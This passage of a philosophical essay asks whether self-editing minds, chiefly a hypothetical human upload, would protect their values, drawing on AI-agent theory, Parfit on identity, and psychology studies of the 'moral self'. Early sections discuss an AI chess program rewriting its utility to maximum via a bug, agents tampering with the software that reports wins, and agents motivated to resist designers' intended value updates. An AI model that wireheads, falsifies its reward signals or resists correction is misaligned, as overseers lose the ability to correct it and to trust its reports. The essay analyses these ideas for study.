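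Imagine that Ruth scores each year by how well her friends are doing, and that γ is 0.9. She expects every year to score 0.6 if her values stay as they are. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so her total is 6. The company offers an edit that would make her regard every possible year as perfect. She would stop calling her friends or helping them, and by her present values each year would score only 0.1. Counting from the first year after the decision, the totals are:

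| How Ruth scores the future | Refuse the edit | Accept the edit | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the values she will have at the time | 6 | 10 | Accept |
| By her present values, assuming she will behave as before | 6 | 6 | Either |
| By her present values, foreseeing how she will behave | 6 | 1 | Refuse |

Everitt and colleagues call the three types hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. They prove that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to adopt a utility function that gives everything the top score, since this guarantees the largest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens, so it no longer has a reason to play well. An ignorant agent is indifferent between changing itself and not changing, so it may ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent may rewrite itself, but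 every later version will choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. It could make itself faster, for example, but would not make itself care about something else.

Everitt and colleagues admit it is "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well by its original utility function, because they define a realistic agent as one that maximises that function. Their theorem is more informative about ties between optimal policies. Bill Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy never changes the agent, and they show that all of a realistic agent's optimal policies are essentially harmless, even if it breaks ties at random.

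The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's choices could lead to. The agent might agree to a change that would make it behave terribly in circumstances it never intends to enter. This is safe for an agent that always follows its plans, but less safe for a person, who might fail to follow a plan and end up in those circumstances.

The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with its evidence. The chess program could keep its utility function and alter the software that reports who won. Likewise, if Ruth valued only receiving good news about her friends, she could keep that value and pay someone to forge their letters. But she wants her friends to flourish whether or not she hears of it, so forged letters would be worthless to her. Omohundro makes the same point about a robot that could either win chess games or increase the number in the register that counts its wins.

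A different offer could change Ruth's mind. Suppose the company offered to look after her friends so well that each year scored 0.7 by her present values, however little she did for them herself. Accepting would then be worth 7 and refusing 6, so she should take the edit for her friends' sake, even though she knows she would stop caring about them.

### When the mind began as a human

Humans don't reliably score the future in any one of these three ways. Someone unsure about moving to the countryside may ask people who have moved whether they are happy there, and give their answers some weight even though the move may have changed their tastes. Ruth might treat her edited copy's advice the same way. Suppose she gives weight *w* to the values she would have after the edit and 1 − *w* to her present values. The edit is then worth 10*w* + 1(1 − *w*), or 1 + 9*w*. It beats refusal, which is worth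 6, when *w* is more than 5/9, or about 56%.

A defender of the argument could reply that a person's respect for her later self's opinion is one of her present values, so she is still judging by those values. This keeps the first premise true, but we can no longer conclude that she would refuse to change them. I think this is the most serious difficulty in applying the argument to uploads, because whether people give their later selves this much weight is a question about human psychology that can't be settled mathematically.

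Conflicting values cause a different problem. In the transcript from MIRI, Yudkowsky says that humans are "wildly inconsistent" and don't really have utility functions. Ruth might prefer spending an evening with her sister to working, working to reading, and reading to seeing her sister. If she would pay a penny for each switch to something she liked better, she could go round this circle until she ran out of money. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove such weaknesses. But Ruth can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal puts a different activity at the top. Unless she minds one reversal less than the others, she can't use her present values to choose among them.

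She could also keep her circular preferences. Bostrom points out that inconsistent beliefs do an agent little harm if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them, and the same seems true of preferences. An upload that rarely trades its evenings has no urgent need to make its preferences consistent.

Values can also compete without being inconsistent. If Ruth is both loyal and ambitious, removing her ambition would give her more time for her friends, and removing her loyalty would help her career, so each value gives her a reason to weaken the other. She may be able to balance the two and keep both, but if her ambition is unusually strong on the day the company calls, she might agree to an edit she would have refused a week earlier. The argument then no longer implies that her values as a whole will last. It still applies to any change that all her values count against.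 Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill is such a case, since as far as we know none of his values favours taking it.

### Wanting to want something else

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. In his best-known example, an addict craves a drug and also wants to be free of the craving, or at least wants it not to determine what he does. He would accept an offer to delete the craving because of values he already has.

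Bostrom's list allows for this, since an agent may have final goals about its own goals. Omohundro allows for it too, but his example is an agent whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. He calls such a function "very obscure" and doubts that anyone would want to build a system with it. People, however, commonly want to have different wants. Smokers may wish they didn't want cigarettes, and a woman may be ashamed of envying her sister.

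Second-order desires change what a mind protects. Ruth would gladly lose her envy, but she has a reason to guard her generosity because she wants to be a generous sister. Second-order desires can also explain why someone would refuse to lose a painful feeling. Ruth hates the pain of grieving for her friend, but she wants to be someone who misses him, so she has a reason to keep her grief.

The second-order desire may not always deserve to win. The addict's craving is also a present desire, and the edit would go against it. Frankfurt's theory helps only if the desires people endorse on reflection have more authority than the ones they merely have. Most people accept this in the case of addiction, but they may be less sure about someone who was brought up to be ashamed of a harmless desire. She might need to question her wish to be rid of the desire, rather than the desire itself. An upload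 could act on either judgement before she had decided which was right.

### Values that are partly unknown

Omohundro expects a self-modifying system to begin by clarifying its goals, because it can't protect them through later changes if it doesn't know what they are. Ruth would find it hard to clarify hers. Bostrom suggests that people may let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are, and he distinguishes a change in a person's values from a change in their beliefs about those values.

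Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* has an example that shows why the distinction matters. The entry concerns what people would want if they knew more, had more time to consider moral arguments and understood themselves better. It imagines a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would discover a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. An upload might actually be able to get such a printout. If the man's final value was the public good, he has only corrected a mistake about how to serve it, which is consistent with the argument. If he simply hated people in green shoes, he has found a value he would rather not have, and whether he keeps it will depend on his second-order desires.

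Moral uncertainty is similar. Suppose Ruth is 70% confident that her friends should come before strangers. She could have the company make this opinion permanent, or she could keep thinking about it for ten years, after which she expects to have a 90% chance of holding the right view. If she wants to do what is right, she should keep thinking. But if putting her friends first is itself her final value, she should make the opinion permanent now, because she might change her mind during those ten years.

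Everitt and colleagues found the same problem in artificial agents. If designers intend an agent's utility function to change as it learns what they want, a realistic agent will evaluate that change using its initial utility function, and so have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Moral uncertainty therefore doesn't refute the argument, but if Ruth thinks she could be wrong about morality, it gives her reason to protect her ability to revise her opinions rather than the opinions she has now. Whether moral growth would then justify changing her deeper values is a harder question.

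### Bad predictions and weak wills

Gandhi knows what his pill does, but Ruth usually won't know as much about an edit, because its effects can spread through her mind in ways that no test detects. Everitt and colleagues assume that their agents know how each action would modify them, and they say that future work should relax this assumption.

Uncertainty about an edit does not always justify refusing it. Suppose that better working memory would let Ruth help her friends more and raise each year's score from 0.6 to 0.65, for a total of 6.5. Suppose also that it has a chance *p* of turning her into the contented woman who neglects them, which is worth 1. The edit is then worth 6.5 − 5.5*p* on average, which exceeds 6 if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. A rational Ruth would therefore accept a 5% risk of losing the values she is trying to serve. Humans take comparable risks when they accept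 a demanding job that might harden them. The murder pill case seems clear because the pill's effect is certain and it offers Gandhi nothing in return. A series of pills that each changed him slightly would be much harder to judge.

A mind can also judge correctly and then fail to act on its judgement. Ruth might decide on a calm morning that she should keep her grief, then accept the edit at three the next morning because she can't bear another hour of it. Weakness of will undermines the fifth premise, and therefore the prediction that she will refuse, but she still has the same reason to refuse. Such a lapse also matters more for an upload than for most humans. Someone who breaks a diet can usually regret it the next day, but Ruth's edit might remove the values that would have made her regret accepting it.

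Ruth also has a reason to change other parts of herself, because her will is sometimes weak. If she often means to call a friend and then doesn't, better self-control might raise her score from 0.6 to 0.8 a year without changing what she wants. The argument supports that edit, if it is safe, for the same reason that it opposes the edit for contentment. So Ruth could follow the argument and still end up with a very different temperament.

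### Editing the standard itself

An upload might also edit the standard by which she judges her edits. Suppose Ruth checks whether she is still a loyal friend by asking whether she visits people when they are ill and tells them unwelcome truths. If an edit made her forget to visit, she could notice that she was failing the test. But if an edit also changed her idea of loyalty to never upsetting anybody, she might stop telling the truth and still pass.

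*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) examines systems that can modify themselves in this way. Perrier represents the system's state as a vector and applies three operators to it. *U* updates the system, *D* distinguishes its parts from one another, and *R* builds a description of the system from those distinctions. If the commutator UD − DU is zero, updating the system and drawing the distinctions gives the same result in either order, so the update has left the distinctions alone. If it isn't zero, the update has interfered with them. Perrier proves that this interference generally spreads to *R*, except where terms in the calculation cancel. When it does, the system's description of its updated self differs from an updated version of its old description.

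Perrier calls self-modification weak if it preserves some structure by which we can still recognise the system, and strong if no such structure is certain to survive. He argues that people who define superintelligence by unlimited self-modification are describing the strong kind, which may undermine the lasting identity they also assume. Existing programs do not achieve strong self-modification. Promptbreeder, for example, rewrites the prompts that produce and evaluate its future prompts, but part of its evaluation machinery stays fixed.

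His theorems are about identity. He mentions values mainly in a closing remark that strong self-modification could also make a system's values and commitments less secure. The theorems don't show that a mind would want to modify itself so thoroughly. A model by Everitt and colleagues partly answers whether it would. Their agents can replace their entire utility function at every step, but a realistic agent keeps the one it has because it evaluates each replacement with its current function. Gandhi could likewise refuse a pill that changed his idea of murder, since he would judge the pill by his present idea.

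Perrier's worry is more troubling when a change is accidental. Suppose Ruth buys an edit to make her more tactful, and it also changes her idea of loyalty without anyone noticing. She will judge the next edit she is offered by the changed standard, and if she is perfectly rational, she will protect that standard as carefully as she would have protected the old one. To discover the mistake, she would need a standard that the edit had not affected. Perrier notes that engineers identify ordinary software by records kept outside the program, such as its version history. A saved state could serve as such a record for Ruth if she were willing to trust an earlier self's judgement over her own.

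She could instead refuse every edit she could not prove safe, but proof has limits too. Perrier cites work by Fallenstein and Soares on agents that rely on a formal proof system to approve their successors. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that insisted on such a proof might have to reject even a successor that reasoned exactly as it did. People trust their future selves without proof, so an upload could avoid this obstacle by accepting good evidence instead, at the risk that the evidence was wrong.

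*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, a forum post about AI, concludes more generally that when a mind keeps changing itself, whatever continues to guide it must do something that keeps that guiding influence in place. If this is right, how long one of Ruth's values lasts may have little to do with how much it matters to her. Her distrust of salesmen leads her to examine every offer, including offers to make her more trusting. Her affection for her sister matters far more to her, but she could lose it more easily unless she habitually checked what each edit would do to it.

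## Keeping one's identity and keeping one's values are different things

When the company offers Ruth an edit, she might want to be sure that the woman who wakes up afterwards is still Ruth, and that whoever wakes up still wants what Ruth wants. An edit could preserve her identity without her values, or the reverse. The two are easy to confuse because on most days she keeps both without trying.

| | Final values kept | Final values lost |
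|---|---|---|
| Same person | An ordinary day | A convert who remembers his old life but wants other things |
| Different person | A stranger or distant copy who shares the person's aims | Complete replacement |

A banker converts and joins a monastery. He remembers his deals, recognises his brother and still plays the piano, but he no longer wants money or the things it bought him. On nearly every theory of identity, he is the same man. He has lost some connectedness to his earlier self but remains continuous with him.

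Parfit's story of a Replica on Mars, which *Persons in Prospect* quotes, illustrates the opposite case, in which a person's values continue although the person dies. Parfit imagines that he is about to die on Earth while an exact copy of him lives on Mars. The Replica tries to console him by videophone, saying that he loves Parfit's wife, will help her care for the children, and will finish Parfit's book, since he has all the drafts and all of Parfit's intentions. The two men are talking to each other, so they are two people, yet much of what the dying man wanted to happen will still happen. On Parfit's own view, that makes his prospect about as good as ordinary survival. A stranger can also bring about some of what a person wanted. If Ruth and a donor she has never met both support a hospice, the hospice keeps some of its income whichever of them dies.

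In the last case, the company overwrites Ruth's program with a mind that has none of her memories or aims. Anyone who cares about either surviving or keeping their values has a reason to refuse that.

### The nobleman's promise

Parfit also describes a man who treats the loss of his values as his own death. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. In the story as quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), he tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me." If he loses them, she is to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self". She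 promises, but his ideals later fade and he asks her to revoke the document.

LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* points out that Parfit does not claim the older man who asks her is numerically a different person from the young one. The theories give little support for that claim, since the older man has the same body, remembers signing the document and has changed gradually. The young man also cannot make his ideals essential to him by declaring that they are. If he could, a man who declared his love of oysters essential to him would die when he stopped liking them. The young man's declaration makes better sense as an instruction to his wife about whose wishes to follow.

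It is harder to say who has authority over the estate. If the young and older husband are the same man, he should be able to release his wife from her promise, since the person who receives a promise can normally do so. But he foresaw this and asked her to ignore any release, and it is unclear whether anyone can give up that power in advance. If the older man is someone else, he can't release her from a promise she made to her young husband, and she may feel that giving in would betray the man she married. But then the young man had no right to give away the land, because he had not yet inherited it when he signed, and it would later belong to someone else.

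So treating the two as different people strengthens the wife's reason to keep her promise and weakens the young man's claim to the land. In an earlier essay, Parfit (1973) argued that weaker psychological connections make past commitments less binding, which seems to favour the older man. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), a reply in *Analysis*, argues that the case is more complex than Parfit supposes and that his view might be much harder to live by than he allows.

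If the nobleman were an upload, his wife could restart a version saved on the day of the promise and ask him what to do. But she already knows what the young man wanted, and restarting him would leave two men claiming the same inheritance.

The young man cares more about giving the peasants his land than about his own survival. He would get what he wanted even if he died the week after signing, as long as the document stood and the peasants got their farms. If he kept the land and lived to be ninety, he would have failed to do what mattered most to him, despite surviving. When he says that he will cease to exist, he is talking about his identity in order to protect a value.

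### Which losses make someone a different person

Other people talk the way the nobleman does. Parfit counts the links without ranking them, but psychologists have asked ordinary people to rank them. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on Americans recruited online. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant in 2049 whose surgeons replace damaged parts of his brain. Each person read one of five outcomes and rated their agreement with the claim that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

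When Jim thought and acted as before, the average was 2.3. It was 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Losing all his memories raised it to 3.7, and so did losing all his desires. When he lost his moral conscience, so that he could not tell right from wrong or feel for people who were suffering, the average was 4.8. This was the only case in which people leaned towards saying he was no longer Jim.

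Another experiment asked 209 people how much a pill would change someone if it permanently removed a single trait, from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different). A further 79 imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how far each change in him had altered his "true self". The averages follow a similar order:

| What changes | Pill | Old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61% | 62% |
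| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Memories | 39% | 36% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

The averages combine memories with very different scores. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%, compared with 22% for memories of commuting. Likewise, a person had changed by 69% if they could no longer recognise loved ones, but by only 19% if they could no longer recognise celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to identity largely because of their connection with other people.

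The remaining two experiments concerned souls. When 318 people imagined Jim's soul moving to a new body, they expected his moral traits to go with it more than his memories or tastes. When 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation, they picked every moral trait more often than any other kind of trait. They chose honesty in 89% of its pairings and intelligence in 38%. The pattern was the same whether or not people believed in souls or reincarnation. *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (Feldman and Wong, 2025) reports a successful replication of this work and extends it to religion and ideology.

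### Families who have seen it happen

Judgements about imagined pills are a weak guide to how people judge real loss, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied illness in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*. They recruited 248 people, mostly patients' spouses and partners, through online support groups. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, which typically attacks memory. Another 76 had frontotemporal dementia, whose behavioural form often makes people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a motor neurone disease that mainly affects movement.

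The families rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for motor neurone disease, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Across all the identity questions, ratings for motor neurone disease and frontotemporal dementia differed by about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large. Severity does not explain the difference, because the three illnesses interfered about equally with daily life.

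Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each symptom contributed to the family's sense that the patient had become someone else, holding the other symptoms constant. When moral traits had changed by one standard deviation more, that sense was about 0.73 standard deviations stronger. Loss of language had a small effect (a standardised coefficient of 0.15), and they detected no effect from memory loss, depression or changes in non-moral personality. Even among the Alzheimer's patients, moral change was the only significant predictor.

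These results need some caution. Each relative rated the patient's morals and his identity in the same survey, and a wife who feels that her husband is no longer the same person may remember him as kinder than he was. The estimate for memory loss among Alzheimer's patients was also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect (0.28, with a p-value of about 0.10). Finally, the relatives were describing someone else, and Strohminger and Nichols suggest that a person who lost her memories might feel the loss more keenly than her friends would. Ruth is deciding about herself, so memory may count for more in her case.

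### Change for the better

The patients had mostly changed for the worse. In a 2015 article in *Analysis*, Kevin Tobia tested whether the direction of change matters. He used a story based on Phineas Gage, the railway foreman whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his head. In the version that Knobe quotes in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Phineas is extremely kind before the accident and very different after it. Other participants read about an equally large change for the better. Participants then read about two people arguing over the case, one of whom thinks that Phineas has changed in some respects but is the same person, and marked how far they sided with each. *One—But Not the Same*, a paper on commonsense ideas of identity, reports that they were more inclined to call Phineas the same person if he had improved.

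Tobia suspects that Parfit's nobleman example is convincing partly because many readers think a man who stops caring about peasants has become worse. If the nobleman had started out opposed to socialism and come to pity his tenants, fewer readers might agree that he had ceased to exist.

An improvement can still seem a large change. In the study of the old friend, the seven moral changes for the worse, such as becoming cruel, average 65%, and the seven for the better, such as becoming generous, average 60%, well above the figure for any other kind of trait. *Investigating the Moral Self* summarises work by Prinz and Nichols (2016), which similarly found that moral change in either direction disrupted identity more than memory loss did.

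One explanation for the difference is that people believe in a "true self", the deepest part of a person, and assume it is good. So a drunk seems to become himself when he sobers up, while a sober man seems to lose himself when he starts drinking. Newman, Bloom and Knobe found this pattern in 2014 in experiments with 130 and 201 people. De Freitas and colleagues later adapted the design to study misanthropy and culture, and again found that people consistently tended to regard the true self as morally good.

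In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the 2014 experiments with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of four good changes to a person's true self, compared with 2.1 of four bad ones and 1.5 of four neutral ones. The effect appeared again but was smaller. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in answers a factor explains, fell from 0.39 to 0.20. The pattern also did not hold in every story. In one about a boss, 59% of those who read about a change for the worse attributed it to the true self, compared with 44% of those who read about a change for the better.

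Participants in the second experiment rated changes that liberals and conservatives would judge differently, such as an atheist becoming religious or a sexist coming to believe in equality. On a nine-point scale of how much the change came from the person's true self, liberals gave liberal changes 6.1 and conservative ones 4.9. Conservatives gave liberal changes 5.6 and conservative ones 6.6. This effect was much larger than in 2014, with a partial eta squared of 0.35 compared with 0.04.

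### From what people judge to what is so

Losing her moral character would not necessarily end a person's existence. If it did, nobody could survive losing her deepest moral values, and the banker's conversion might belong in a different row of the table.

The studies don't support that inference. Starmans and Bloom objected in 2018 that this research confuses identity with similarity, a criticism that *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* sets out to answer. People say "he's a different person since he stopped drinking" without believing that the drinker has died. The percentage scales encourage participants to answer in this looser sense. Participants in the pill experiment gave a cure for short-sightedness a score of 32%, but surely none of them thought that the cure would partly end a person's existence.

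Tobia's question is better, because it separates being different from being someone else. But a change from kind to cruel is as large as a change from cruel to kind, so neither similarity nor continuity should depend on the direction. If people's verdicts do depend on it, as his result suggests, they must also be responding to something else, probably their own approval of the change. The political results also suggest this, because liberals and conservatives disagree, according to what they value, about whether the same conversion reveals a man's true self or conceals it, and it can't do both.

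People may not even be responding to morality. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose report three studies in which judgements of identity depended directly on whether a person kept his purpose rather than his moral character. One study concerned a hacker of bad character who is injured in an accident. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's work, the philosopher William Hirstein thinks that Gage may indeed have become someone else, but because he lost the capacity for rational control rather than because he became less good.

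Moral traits such as kindness and honesty are also only some of people's final values, the things they want for their own sake or build their lives around. Removing someone's wish to be a doctor scored just 36% in the pill experiment. When Jim lost every desire he had, people still leaned slightly towards calling him Jim, though a Jim who wanted nothing would be useless to the nobleman.

We can learn more from the evidence about what uploads might do than about whether they would survive doing it. If Ruth feels that a callous woman could not be her, she has a motive to refuse an edit that would make her callous, whether or not she is right about identity. She might also welcome an edit that made her more generous, and feel more herself afterwards. But her feeling would be a poor safeguard for her values. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people with more psychopathic traits give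 morality less weight, or no special weight, when they judge identity. An upload who became slightly callous might therefore care less about callousness the next time she asked whether she was still herself.

### Two constraints on an upload

Suppose the nobleman is now an upload and must accept one of two offers. The company can remove his socialism and leave his memories, skills and affections as they are. Or it can delete him and every saved copy of him, and give his estate to a stranger who will distribute it to the peasants more competently than he could. He should take the first offer if he only wants to survive, and the second if he only wants the peasants to have the land.

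For an upload who cares about survival, the limits depend on which theory of identity is true, or which one she believes. If continuity is enough for survival, Ruth's 459 small edits would be safe for her whatever they did to her values, but making the same changes in one night would not be. The one value she does have to protect is her wish to survive, because a later self without it might agree to be deleted.

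An upload who cares only about a cause would not mind how fast he changed. He would accept losing his childhood memories, tripling his intelligence and acquiring a different sense of humour overnight, provided that the resulting mind served the cause as well as he did. He would refuse even a tiny edit that turned him against it. He normally has a reason to stay alive, because he can do more for the cause running than deleted, but he loses that reason if someone else would do the work better and needs his hardware.

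Most people want to keep both their identity and their values, and many of the things they value involve them personally. Ruth wants her sister to have company in old age, and she also wants to be the one who keeps her company. A kind stranger could satisfy the first wish but not the second. Parfit's Replica will love the children, but a father who wants to bring them up himself has to ask whether the Replica is him. For someone with values like these, an edit has to preserve both the person and what she cares about, so she can accept fewer changes than someone who cares only about surviving or only about preserving her values.

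Ruth would probably survive the edit to her grief on any theory that lets an upload survive, since it removes one disposition and keeps her memories. If her cause is her living friends' happiness, the edit might even help, because she would stop losing whole afternoons to grief. Her main reason to refuse, then, is that she wants to go on missing her friend.

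## Whether people avoid changes to who they are

Ruth is imaginary, so we can't learn from her how often real people would refuse. But psychologists have asked people whether they would take pills to improve their character, and many were wary of a pill for traits they said they would like more of. Millions of people have nevertheless done things that change character, such as having children, emigrating or taking psychedelic drugs.

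### Kindness in a pill

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as ease in company, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. The blog Mind Hacks, in *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), lists the 19 traits by how fundamental they seemed to participants. Reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness ranked lowest, self-control and creativity were in the middle, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness ranked highest. Participants mentioned authenticity more than any other worry.

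Participants who found an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legalised, but no more willing to take it themselves. A society of uploads might therefore permit an edit that most uploads consider acceptable but few choose to make.

But a change of wording removed this reluctance. When an advertisement described the same drug as enabling a person's fundamental self, rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in improving a fundamental trait and no longer preferred less fundamental improvements. If uploads respond similarly, the company might sell more grief edits by promising to restore Ruth's old self than by promising her a calmer new one.

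The participants were American students, and nobody offered them a real drug. There were 357 of them, according to *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014). They were also considering an increase in a good trait, whereas Ruth's edit would remove something she values, so people might resist it more strongly.

Identity also seems to be only one of several reasons people object to such changes. In one study, 1,408 Canadians and Americans read about someone taking a pill to improve one of twelve traits. The more they thought the pill altered the person's core features, the less comfortable they were with it, but the correlation was modest. Those who disliked the idea mostly said the person didn't need the pill.

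Schelle and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of attitudes to drugs that improve thinking, and found that people worried about medical safety, pressure to keep up with others, and fairness. Results on authenticity were mixed. In one survey, most of the 1,547 German students would consider such a drug only if assured it was safe, and in British surveys, students had stronger moral objections to drugs they thought were riskier. An upload that could test an edit on a copy for a year would have less reason to worry about safety, so some of the caution people express about pills would disappear. Researchers have not measured how much would remain.

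People also care about how a change comes about. In *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement*, participants imagined that their own child was either bullying a classmate or being bullied. The school offered the bully a four-week programme to increase empathy, using either a daily pill or a daily video game. Participants said whether they supported the programme, whether the whole population should have to take part, and whether they would join it themselves. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* reports that the 293 American participants were open to making people more moral without drugs but disapproved of using drugs to do it. So they did not object to greater empathy as such. A direct edit to an uploaded mind resembles the pill, though an upload could still read novels or see a therapist.

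### Wanting to be a little different

The results are very different when surveys don't mention pills. In *Goals to change personality traits*, Hudson and Roberts (2014) asked people whether they wanted to change their Big Five traits, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Depending on the trait, between 87% and 97% wanted to change at least somewhat, according to W. W. Norton's *Personality Change*, a textbook chapter. Hudson (2018) gives a similar range, 85% to 95%, for people who want to move toward the socially desirable end of each trait.

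Those figures include people who want only a small change, such as being slightly tidier. Trying to change is a stricter measure than wanting to. W. W. Norton reports that 61% of more than 15,000 college-age people in over 60 countries said they were trying to change. The share ranged from about 21% in Kenya to 82% in Thailand. About 30% of those who described their goals mentioned greater emotional stability, the most common goal.

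People work to improve their mood, relaxation and recovery from upsets, even though all three ranked in the more fundamental half of Riis's list. This makes it hard to conclude from the pill studies that people protect whatever they find fundamental. They may feel more in control of a change when they make it through effort than when they take a pill. They may also think of a calmer self as the one they had all along, since Lee and Feldman confirmed that people tend to attribute improvements to a person's true self.

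Wanting to change doesn't guarantee much change. In *Volitional personality trait change*, Hudson and Fraley (2015) ran two 16-week experiments. Participants who began with a goal of increasing a trait tended to report more of it, and more of the daily behaviour that goes with it, as the weeks passed. However, they were rating themselves and knew what they had hoped for. In the University of Arizona's *Want to Change Your Personality?*, Erica Baranski's participants changed little through desire alone. Baranski deliberately left them alone between her two rounds of measurement, whereas Hudson checked on his participants during the study, which may have kept them working towards their goals.

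This matters for uploads because adult character is fairly stable, and that stability may reflect how hard character is to change rather than a wish to keep it. Someone who has tried and failed for ten years to become more patient might accept an edit within minutes of hearing about it. But the goals in these surveys are mostly small improvements that friends and employers would welcome too. The surveys don't cover whether anyone wants to stop loving a sister or to care about a different cause, so people could strongly want better traits and still firmly refuse to change their final values.

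### Changes that people go looking for

Most adults become parents, many people emigrate, and some convert to a new religion. People know that these choices can change what they care about. But someone who has a child usually wants the child, not the new priorities that come with it, and might decline those priorities if they were offered separately. Religious conversion is closer to a deliberate change of values, but a convert normally thinks he has discovered something true, so he sees the change as correcting a mistake. These choices are therefore good evidence that people will tolerate being changed for the sake of something else, but weak evidence that they seek change.

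Psychedelic drugs can change people much faster. In 2011 Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths reported on 52 volunteers who had taken a high dose of psilocybin, the active substance in "magic" mushrooms. Openness rose in those who had a full mystical experience, and was still above its starting level more than a year later. Psychedelics can also change beliefs. In 2021 Christopher Timmermann and colleagues reported that people surveyed before and after psychedelic ceremonies had shifted away from the view that everything is physical, and that part of this shift persisted for six months. Most people who attend such a ceremony hope for a change of this kind, so it is hard to separate the drug's effect from their expectations.

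Some people who take psychedelics change in ways they didn't ask for. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, which discusses psychedelics as an aid to voluntary moral change, cites interviews by Noorani and colleagues (2018) with people who had taken psilocybin in a trial to help them stop smoking. Besides insights into why they smoked, several described becoming more altruistic and more sensitive to beauty. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* holds that such drugs facilitate moral change without determining it, because users can still think critically about what the experience seemed to reveal. A direct edit to Ruth's emotions would skip this critical reflection unless the company built it in.

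### A stimulator that can be switched off

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a small region of the brain, most often to relieve Parkinson's disease. Doctors can adjust or stop the pulses, so it is probably the existing treatment most similar to an upload's edit to its own mind.

Some patients feel that deep brain stimulation has changed who they are. In a 2006 study, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and again 18 to 24 months afterwards. The patients moved much better, but many felt strange to themselves, and one said that she no longer felt like herself. But other patients have said that relief from their symptoms gave them back the self that illness had taken away.

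Some patients feel changed, but it is not clear how many, or how often the stimulation is responsible. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2018 and found that many ethics papers relied on a small number of first-hand studies and case reports, many of which did not measure personality. Patients also change for other reasons. Doctors usually reduce their medication after the operation, the disease continues to progress, and a marriage organised around caring for a sick partner may not suit someone who has recovered.

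A Dutch case that Albert Leentjens and colleagues described in 2004 is more useful for thinking about uploads. Stimulation relieved a man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. With the stimulator off, his mood was normal but he was bedridden. His doctors doubted that he could decide properly while manic, so they turned it off to ask which condition he preferred. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. He was in his ordinary state of mind when he accepted a large change to his mood so that he could move. He is only one patient, but his choice is a counterexample to the idea that people always put their usual character first. The case also suggests a procedure for Ruth, who could try the edit for a month, though somebody would have to decide whether to ask the edited Ruth or the saved one about keeping it.

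### Thinking that one has finished changing

People may refuse an edit because they compare it with staying as they are, even though they would change anyway. *The end of history illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) measured the personality, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The psychologists compared, for example, the predictions of 18-year-olds with the recollections of 28-year-olds (Live Science, *You May Not Recognize Yourself in 10 Years*). At every age, people believed they had changed a good deal but would change relatively little in the future.

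The belief also affected what people would pay. On average, participants offered $129 for a ticket to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 for a concert the following week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. They seemed to assume that their current tastes would last better than their old ones had. An upload with the same illusion might pay a lot to preserve its current character, and might refuse an edit to protect a self that ten more years of ordinary life would have changed anyway.

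Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the argument relies on people's memories of their former selves and would be more convincing with data on actual change. People who like to think they have made progress may well exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case the gap between remembered and predicted change would come partly from false memories.

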